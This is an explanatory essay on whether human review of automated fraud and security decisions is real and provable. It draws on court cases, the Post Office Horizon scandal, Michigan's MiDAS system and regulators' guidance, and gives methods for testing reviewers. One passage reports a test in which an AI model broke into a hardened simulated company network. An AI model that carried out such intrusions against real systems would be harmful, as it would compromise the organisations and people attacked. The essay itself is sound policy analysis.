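The Dutch government's SyRI system linked data from several agencies and produced risk reports on people it flagged for possible fraud investigation. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because the law revealed too little about the risk indicators and the model. The court accepted that a risk report significantly affected people but did not decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied, so the government lost without a ruling on how much its investigators contributed. The court also quoted an advisory opinion that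 an authority relying partly on a self-learning system cannot properly justify its decisions, because its staff do not know why the system made a connection.

Italian judges went further on the role of humans. Software at the education ministry had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, required "full knowability", meaning an explanation of the procedure and data that judges and citizens could understand. It did not require the ministry to publish the code. That September an administrative court in Lazio held that software may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in public decisions, however precise it becomes.

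Private companies faced a different test. In the German SCHUFA case, the Advocate General considered the lender's own decision purely formal if the credit score had already determined it. The Amsterdam appeal court similarly asked what Uber's employees had contributed.

The Lazio test is the strictest because it requires a person to have led the decision, whereas the SCHUFA and Uber cases require only that a person made a real difference to it. An official who corrects the software in one case out of ten might meet the SCHUFA and Uber standard but fail the Lazio test. However, the Italian judges relied on principles of public administration, which do not bind a bank.

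### Who has to prove what

In a data protection case, the organisation has to prove that its review was real once the person disputes it. Uber lost on this point because it could not show that its review was more than a "purely symbolic act". An organisation that relies on an exception to Article 22 must also show that the exception applies. A person who wants compensation generally has to prove the harm and what caused it.

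In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In England and Wales, however, it does not normally have to prove that its computers were working. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts there presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), evidence that the software may have malfunctioned shifts the burden to whoever relies on its output.

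Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party to prove that a computer was operating properly before using a document it had produced. In 1997, the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, preferred a presumption. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes its wording: "the courts will presume that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". The Commission made clear that this included computers. Parliament then repealed section 69, and Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* reports that the Post Office had supported the change.

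### The Post Office convictions

Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches. When it showed that a branch should have held more cash than it did, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, of theft or false accounting. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. But the software had not been working properly, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions.

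The reliability of Horizon's figures was the weakest part of the prosecution's case, and the presumption meant that prosecutors did not have to prove it. The subpostmaster then needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* cites the cases of Seema Misra and Lee Castleton as examples of how hard it was to prove that the computer had failed. Jo Hamilton, another wrongly convicted subpostmaster, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working.

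The number of convictions the presumption caused is less clear. The Ministry of Justice press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says a new rule would not stop someone from misleading a court. This is true, but the presumption and the disclosure failures reinforced each other. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must look at its fault records, and the defence can then ask about them.

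The old law would not necessarily have protected the subpostmasters either, because proving that a computer works can become a formality, just as human review can. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted proof under section 69 from a store detective who knew the shop's tills but was not a computer expert. A Post Office employee might have given similar evidence about Horizon in good faith.

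For security software, presuming that the computer worked properly does not establish that its flag was right. In the account example, the computer works exactly as its designers intended, and most of its flags are still wrong. It makes some sense to presume that a log correctly recorded a sign-in at 03:42, but that is almost no help in deciding whether the person who signed in was a thief. Even the narrower presumption about the log has critics. Mason (2025) says in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that computer scientists accept no presumption that all software is reliable.

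### Attempts to change the presumption

The Ministry asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. It wanted any change to cover what software generates, including the output of AI, but not what a device only records. A fraud score would therefore be covered, but a text message would not. The distinction could be disputed in cases like Horizon, where the software calculated balances from recorded transactions.

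Members of the House of Lords then tried to abolish the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. Their amendment, debated on 10 March 2026 and reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would still have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister saying that France, Germany and India all demand more proof, and noted that their criminal courts still function.

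The government's main objection has been that almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence, so a heavier burden would cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence used so widely should not be above the law (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). The objection is strong against section 69, which required proof even when nobody doubted the computer, but much weaker against the March amendment, which required proof only after a reasonable challenge. In the same debate, Kidron raised the harder problem of how someone can show that a system is faulty without access to it.

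The amendment's sponsor withdrew it after the minister agreed to pursue changes to the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The committee also worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. Its next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft changes would naturally belong. New rules might make computer evidence easier to challenge, but Arbuthnot complained that this approach leaves the presumption in place.

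### The proposed American rule

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to check that an expert's methods are reliable before the jury hears the expert's opinion. The rule covers experts who rely on AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, says it may not cover a face recognition result presented by someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A party could therefore avoid this check by not calling an expert.

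Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The first version, published in August 2025, applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Many commenters considered that phrase too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet. Others feared the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without an expert. Law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

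The committee's revised draft of May 2026 covers only AI, but it defines AI broadly enough to include a fraud score. A party offering such evidence without an expert witness would have to give notice and show that:

- it will help the judge or jury
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the system applied those methods reliably to the case.

The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain this to the judge, though other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough in exceptional circumstances. The draft's explanatory note suggests what the judge should examine. For a fraud score, this would include whether the training data represented customers like this one, whether anyone had tested the model in similar conditions, and whether the bank's records allow someone to reproduce the score. The judge should also ask whether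 independent evaluators and the other side can access the system.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. An expert could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. For security software, the judge would need to ask which error rate the studies measured, because the system in the account example wrongly flags only 1% of harmless accounts, yet 91% of the accounts it flags are harmless.

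The committee also recognised that nobody can cross-examine a machine, so it suggested that judges warn juries not to assume the machine's output is reliable. Calling a reviewer as a witness only partly solves this problem. The other side can ask what the reviewer checked, but a reviewer who checked nothing cannot defend the machine's score.

Rule 707 had no legal force in late 2026. The advisory committee decided in May not to move it forward, and the committee above it agreed in June, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) dates the next step, a meeting with technical experts and lawyers, to 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

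Even then, it would cover evidence at federal trials but not most security decisions. It would not apply when a bank closes an account or a state agency stops someone's benefits. Judges also do not have to follow most of the rules of evidence when deciding whether to issue search warrants, so police could still seek a warrant based on a software match.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared benefit claimants' reports with their employers' records. One method spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks on benefits.

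MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. They had ten days to answer, but the agency often sent the questions to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If no answer came, the software could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds.

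The software could detect a mismatch, which might mean that the agency had overpaid someone. But fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire proves that someone lied. An official could have phoned the claimant or asked the employer which weeks the person had worked.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and found that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong. Common estimates put the number of people wrongly accused over the whole period at about 40,000. This is more than the number of fully automated findings, so staff must have had some part in many thousands of the mistakes, and their involvement did not reliably protect people from a faulty method.

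In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), claimants sued agency officials and companies that helped build the system, including SAS. They argued that the state had taken their property without due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused at that stage to give the officials immunity from this claim. It held that people clearly had a right to adequate notice and a chance to be heard before the state took their property. The judges had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling did not hold any official or vendor liable.

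In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three in July 2022 that people could sue the state for money when it violated their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, almost nine years after the software had accused some people.

### Vendor, deployer and reviewer

Responsibility is hard to assign because each party controls a different part of the decision. The vendor designs and tests the software. The deployer, the organisation that uses it, sets the threshold, hires the reviewers and decides how long they get. The reviewer controls one case at a time, and sometimes lacks control even over that case.

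The deployer is usually the easiest to sue because it has the contract with the customer or the legal duty to the citizen. Under the GDPR, it also normally answers for unlawful use of personal data. It may try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the vendor's contract may prevent this. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which are often less able to identify the risks. It argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. On that principle, the vendor would be responsible for a flaw in the model and the deployer for a 46-second review.

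A new EU directive makes it easier to sue vendors. From 9 December 2026, national laws must treat software as a product, including software that a company provides as an online service. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. This helps with Kidron's problem, because a person who cannot examine the system may not have to prove the defect if the company withholds evidence.

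But the directive will help few victims of mistaken security decisions. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but generally not lost income alone. A customer might have a claim if faulty software closed an account and destroyed the family photographs in it, but a delivery rider who lost a week's pay would have to sue under another law. The directive also applies only to products sold or put into service after that date.

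The Law Commission proposed similar rules for the UK in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), software developers and anyone who substantially modifies a product could be liable. A bank that retrained a vendor's fraud model might then share the vendor's liability. The proposals are open for comment until January 2027 and are not yet law.

### The moral crumple zone

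The reviewer may take the blame even if nobody sues them. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though they had little control over the system.

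One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which investigators put much of the blame on the operators. A light in the control room had gone out when the system sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. A security analyst whose screen shows "identity verified" could be misled in the same way if the software has checked only that someone entered the right password.

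The subpostmasters fit the idea even better than most reviewers do, because they were the people closest to Horizon, could not inspect it, and were prosecuted for its errors. People with more control have faced consequences much later. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reported that a former head of the Post Office's legal department faced disciplinary proceedings for allegedly failing to cooperate with the public inquiry. The police investigation into the scandal was still under way.

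But removing the named person could leave nobody to answer for a decision. A vendor can say it only supplied a score, and a deployer can say it relied on the vendor. A named reviewer can explain in court what they saw, and knowing they might have to gives them a reason to look carefully and to refuse an action they could not defend. MiDAS shows the danger of having no such person, because claimants often had no official to ask why the agency thought they had lied.

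This argument is convincing only if the reviewer had real control. Otherwise, naming that person would let the organisation blame someone who could not explain the decision to the court.

The duty to explain a decision is separate from the duty to pay compensation for it. The analyst who closed the bank customer's account should have to explain what the payment records showed. The manager who set the threshold and decided how long analysts could spend on each case should have to explain those choices, because they affected far more customers. If the closure was unlawful, the bank should compensate the customer, and it can then argue with its vendor about who bears the cost.

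## Designing and testing review that can be proved

A bank that wants its analyst to be able to explain an account closure in court has to arrange a real review long before anyone sues. A common objection is that there is no time for review, because attacks move faster than people and AI has made them cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168.

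Fifteen hours leaves time for a person to step in, and the simulated company had no security team watching. But waiting for an analyst can still be harmful. At the Illinois facility, the attacker had almost three and a half hours to guess passwords on other people's machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by advising organisations to detect attacks quickly and make sure they can isolate and recover affected systems (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The need for speed is a good reason to let software act first, but it doesn't justify leaving a block in place for days before anyone reviews it.

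### When to review

A team can review a block before it takes effect or soon afterwards. It can also set the block to lapse at a deadline unless a person has confirmed it.

If the software acts first, the wait for review depends on the length of the queue. In the account example, two reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and together clear 168 of the 1,094 flags raised each day. The backlog grows by 926 a day and reaches 4,630 accounts after a five-day week.

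A deadline shifts the burden of slow review from account holders to the company. If every block lapses after four hours, reviewers still reach only 168 cases, but about 846 harmless people whose cases they never open get their accounts back the same day. About 80 intruders also get back in, which gives the company a strong reason of its own to hire reviewers or reduce false positives.

An attacker who knows about the deadline can wait for it, or set off hundreds of false alarms to keep the reviewers busy until the real block expires. It is therefore safer to replace an expiring block with a milder measure than to remove all restrictions. After four hours, the software could restore access to anyone who enters a code sent to the registered phone. This would probably let most of the 846 harmless people back in within a minute while keeping out most of the 80 intruders.

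The best arrangement depends on how easily someone can reverse the action and whom a mistake hurts.

| Action | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating an employee's laptop | Act first, review soon after | A mistake takes minutes to undo, and the employer that chose the threshold bears much of the cost |
| Quarantining a message | Act first, tell the recipient, review soon after | The recipient can ask for the message, but opening a malicious one could do lasting damage |
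| Suspending a customer's account | Act first, with a milder measure after a few hours unless a person confirms the suspension | Every hour can cost the customer messages or income |
| Holding an outgoing payment | Act first, then return the money to the payer's control unless a person confirms the hold | The bank may be unable to recover a payment it has sent, but a long hold can leave a tenant's rent unpaid |
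| Isolating a server that runs a critical service | Review first, unless staff have tested how to restore it | A mistake hurts everyone who depends on the service |
| Closing an account permanently or reporting someone to the police | Review first | The harm is hard to undo, and a temporary block can keep an intruder out in the meantime |

The law can rule out some of these choices. For example, the Platform Work Directive requires a human decision even for a temporary suspension of someone who works through an app.

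A later review does not make the original block a human decision, either under Article 22 or under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The guidance lists freezing a bank account over possible fraud among the decisions that can be significant. A bank that cannot reliably tell which customers a freeze will seriously affect should apply the legal safeguards to everyone.

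With a deadline, however, the suspension that software decides alone lasts only four hours, which may be too short to count as significant. If an analyst then properly reviews the case and confirms a longer suspension, a person has made the decision that does most of the harm. This seems to be the best legal argument for deadlines, but it would fail for a customer who needed the account during those four hours to pay for somewhere to sleep.

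The Dutch regulator, the AP, has taken a similar approach to software that selects people for tax checks. According to a parliamentary answer published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the AP advised in October 2024 that authorities need no specific legal basis for such software if, among other conditions, a selection leads only to steps such as asking questions, and a meaningful manual review precedes any consequences for the person. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, reports that the AP was concerned that such a review did not always take place, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate it.

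### What the override rate can prove

In a survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. The override rate is the easiest figure to offer as proof of review, but it is not enough on its own because two very different teams can have the same rate.

Let *p* be the share of flags that are right, *q* the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong flag, and *w* the chance that a reviewer reverses a right one. Then:

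override rate = (1 − *p*) × *q* + *p* × *w*

The first term is the number of harmless people reviewers release, and the second is the number of real threats they release by mistake. The table compares two teams that each review 10,000 flags.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right (*p*) | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of reversing a wrong flag (*q*) | 90% | 5% |
| Chance of reversing a right flag (*w*) | 0.1% | 0.5% |
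| Override rate | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| Wrongful blocks reversed | 90 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Harmless people still blocked | 10 | 950 |
| Real threats released | 10 | 45 |

Both teams reverse about one flag in a hundred, but Team A catches 90% of wrongful blocks, while Team B catches 5% and leaves 95 times as many harmless people blocked as Team A. Readers cannot work out three unknown quantities from the reversal rate alone.

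The override rate is more useful if the organisation knows how often its software is wrong. Dividing the override rate by the share of flags that are wrong gives the largest share of wrongful blocks that reviewers could have caught, assuming every reversal was correct. Team B overrides 0.95% of flags and 10% of flags are wrong, so it catches at most 9.5% of wrongful blocks, which is strong evidence of poor review. Team A's limit is almost 100%, so the calculation does not show whether its review is good or poor.

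Regulators use the override rate with some caution. In its 2025 consultation draft, the AP called the rate a starting point for further investigation. The AP published the final text on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final text includes override rates among the figures to monitor.

A high override rate does not prove success either. In the account example, perfect reviewers would reverse 91% of flags, but the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, says that an organisation should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. A target for overrides would also be easy to meet. If a manager told analysts to reverse one flag in fifty, they could choose flags whose reversal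 nobody was likely to question.

A team can find out how often the software is wrong by thoroughly investigating a random sample of flags. The EDPS gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example. In the account example, that is about 109 flags a day, or nine hours' work at five minutes each. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, advises organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the errors they will tolerate. Doing this beforehand makes it harder to lower the target after a bad result.

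Random sampling is much worse at finding threats that the software missed. In the example, the software missed five intruders among 98,906 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including even one. The AP's draft still suggests mixing random people whom the software did not select into reviewers' queues. This is useful because a reviewer who knows that some people in the queue were never flagged cannot assume that everyone in it is suspicious.

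### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a verdict the tester knows is wrong, placed among real cases, as in Bono's phishing trial. This lets the tester measure *q* directly. The EDPS describes a version for airport security called Threat Image Projection. Software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one.

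A security team that copied the airport test exactly would test only half of its reviewers' job, which is noticing threats. A reviewer could pass by suspecting everyone. To find out whether review protects harmless people, the team also has to plant cases in which the software appears to have flagged someone harmless.

Suppose software locked out a customer last year after a sign-in from a new phone in Lyon, and the customer later proved the phone was theirs. Someone outside the review team copies the case, changes the name and dates, and removes the later proof, leaving only the evidence an analyst could have found at the time. The case enters the queue with its usual score. The analyst's decision applies to a dummy account, so it affects no real customer, and the analyst learns the right answer afterwards.

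The EDPS's checklist recommends regularly running tests of this kind and recording how accurately and quickly each operator responds, as long as the tests do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. The AP's draft also suggests "mystery-shopping actions" that use deliberately misleading data or outputs.

A perfect score on a few seeded errors is only weak evidence that reviewers rarely miss errors. If reviewers miss a share *m* of such errors, the chance that they catch all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a miss rate of 10% and 30 seeded errors, that chance is about 4%, so catching all 30 supports a miss rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence. When reviewers miss none, this upper limit is about 3/*n*.

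| Seeded errors | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |

Reviewing 30 seeded errors at five minutes each takes two and a half hours of analysts' time. If seeded errors make up 2% of the 168 cases two reviewers handle in a day, the test takes about nine working days. A test with 300 seeded errors would take about 18 weeks. These limits on the miss rate apply to the team as a whole. If each reviewer saw 15 of the 30 seeded errors and caught them all, each reviewer's miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

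No regulator quoted here says what miss rate is acceptable. The final text from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) offers examples and questions, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government page. The AP's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says the text does not settle when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it seriously affects someone. The EDPS says its checklist is not a formal test of compliance. The UK may eventually get firmer rules, since the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says its guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

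Until then, an organisation has to choose a limit and justify it. A team that isolates laptops for ten minutes might accept the 10% limit that 30 seeded errors can support, but one that closes bank accounts permanently has good reason to run the longer test.

The test must also include flags that the team knows to be right, because a reviewer who reversed everything would catch every seeded error. Measuring *w* this way takes many more cases. To support Team A's figure of 0.1%, reviewers would have to uphold about 3,000 correct flags without a mistake. It is more practical to follow up every real reversal and check whether the account turns out to belong to an intruder.

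A manager who wants a good result can plant obvious errors or warn the analysts that a test is coming. Analysts may also learn to recognise test cases, for example by noticing that the accounts have no history before last month. It helps if someone outside the team selects the cases from real mistakes, including successful appeals, and keeps every result.

The formula can also help detect a test that overstates how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose the sample of flags shows that 90% are right, and the tests show that reviewers reverse 90% of wrong flags and 0.1% of right ones. At work, they should then override about 9% of flags. If they override 1%, the seeded errors were probably too easy, or the reviewers work differently when they think nobody is testing them.

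Tests can make reviewers more timid if managers use the results to punish them. The AP's draft warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning the algorithm, and the EDPS's checklist calls for looking for the causes of failures in the system. If every analyst misses the customer with the new phone, the likely cause is a screen that does not show the phone's purchase or the customer's travel history.

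### Time, second opinions and appeals

Time per case is easy to measure, but it can only show that a review was too short. An analyst who confirms a closure in five seconds has not read the payment records, but one who takes five minutes may not have read them either. The AP's draft says that no single length of time suits every decision. The spread of times is more informative than the average, because real cases differ in difficulty. If an analyst spends between 44 and 48 seconds on every case, that suggests a routine, even if the average meets the company's target.

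Analysts can get around a minimum review time by leaving the case open while they do something else. A log of which records they opened is harder to fake, though they can still open records without reading them. The EDPS's checklist also addresses the cause of these shortcuts by recommending a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work.

In a blind second review, another analyst examines the same case without knowing the first analyst's verdict. The EDPS contrasts this with sequential review, in which the second person checks a decision already made. Sequential review gives more time for reflection, but the first verdict can influence the second. Blind review works best if both analysts also decide before they see the software's verdict. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS's checklist recommends independent review by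 more than one person and a procedure for resolving disagreements.

High agreement between two reviewers can be misleading. If each confirms a random 99% of flags without reading them, they will still agree on about 98%. Two careful reviewers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty data, and colleagues who sit near each other can compare answers. The cases on which reviewers disagree are more useful, especially if a third person investigates who was right.

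Appeals can reveal errors that internal checks miss, because the affected person may have evidence the company lacks. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, advises organisations to analyse the results of appeals, since frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system. It also says that spot checks cannot replace a review the affected person requests.

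The reversal rate on appeal depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose a company wrongly blocks 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal, and reviewers restore 40 accounts. The reviewers have reversed 80% of the wrongful blocks they saw, but 960 people are still locked out. The company could make its figures look better by hiding the appeal form, rejecting more appeals, or restoring accounts informally without recording a reversal. It should therefore publish the number of blocks and appeals alongside the reversals, so that a sudden fall in appeals after a change to the form is easy to see.

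### What a review record must hold

A court must be able to reconstruct a single review from its record years later. In the case of the bank customer who received six payments from strangers in a day, a useful record would contain the answers to five questions.

| Question | What to keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the case? | The reviewer's name, role and training, and whether they knew a colleague's verdict | A fraud analyst, trained on this rule in March, who had not seen the first analyst's verdict |
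| What did they see? | A copy of the evidence on screen, the score, and the version of the rule or model | Six payments of £400, a score of 0.87 and version 12 of the rule |
| When did they see it? | The times of the flag, block, review, decision and notices | Block and first notice at 14:02, case opened at 14:31, call to the customer at 14:40, decision at 14:52 |
| What could they do? | The actions open to the reviewer, and any that needed someone else's approval | Restore the account, hold only the new money, ask for documents or keep the block |
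| Why did they confirm or reverse? | The evidence for and against, and the person's reply | Four payers had reported a scam to their banks, and the customer said the money was for raffle tickets but could not name the school |

Without the entry on available actions, which is easy to overlook, a court cannot tell whether the analyst chose to keep the whole account blocked or had no way to hold only the suspicious money. The ICO's draft on safeguards similarly recommends an audit trail of key decision points and says organisations should understand why any alternatives the system considered were not preferred.

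Reasons for confirmations matter more in court than reasons for reversals, because the people who sue are usually those whose blocks a reviewer confirmed. The EDPS's checklist calls for organisations to record and analyse all overrides, and the ICO's toolkit calls for a log of overrides with reasons, but a log of overrides alone would omit these people's cases. The toolkit also recommends logging reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, which is the better rule. If a short reason takes 30 seconds to write, the two reviewers would spend a combined 84 minutes a day writing reasons for their 168 cases, or a tenth of their working time.

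Reviewers can also fake reasons. The same sentence in 500 records suggests that someone pasted it. A detailed, accurate reason may come from an AI assistant rather than the reviewer. In Banstola and colleagues' study, university analysts reused the assistant's text in 91% of tickets. The system should therefore keep the assistant's draft alongside the reviewer's changes. It should also timestamp each entry automatically and save corrections as new entries, so that nobody can rewrite a reason after a complaint arrives.

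An organisation that buys its software needs to settle what the system will log before signing the contract. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS's checklist, suggests asking whether the logs let the buyer reconstruct how the system reached a decision, and whether they record the reasons for overrides. If the vendor keeps only the latest score, the bank may be unable to show what its analyst saw, even if the analyst reviewed the case carefully.

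Detailed records also create a privacy risk, because each one copies some of a customer's financial data. The EDPS's checklist recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer does not need, which also keeps it out of the record. The bank can restrict access to the rest and delete it once nobody can bring a claim.

Records need more detail when an AI agent carries out the action, because the agent may pass parts of the task to other agents and use a login that belongs to none of the people involved. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge. They find that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. If an agent blocked an account, a log containing only its login would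 not identify anyone the court could question. The record would also have to show who gave the agent the task, what the agent was allowed to do, which command it sent and what information prompted it.
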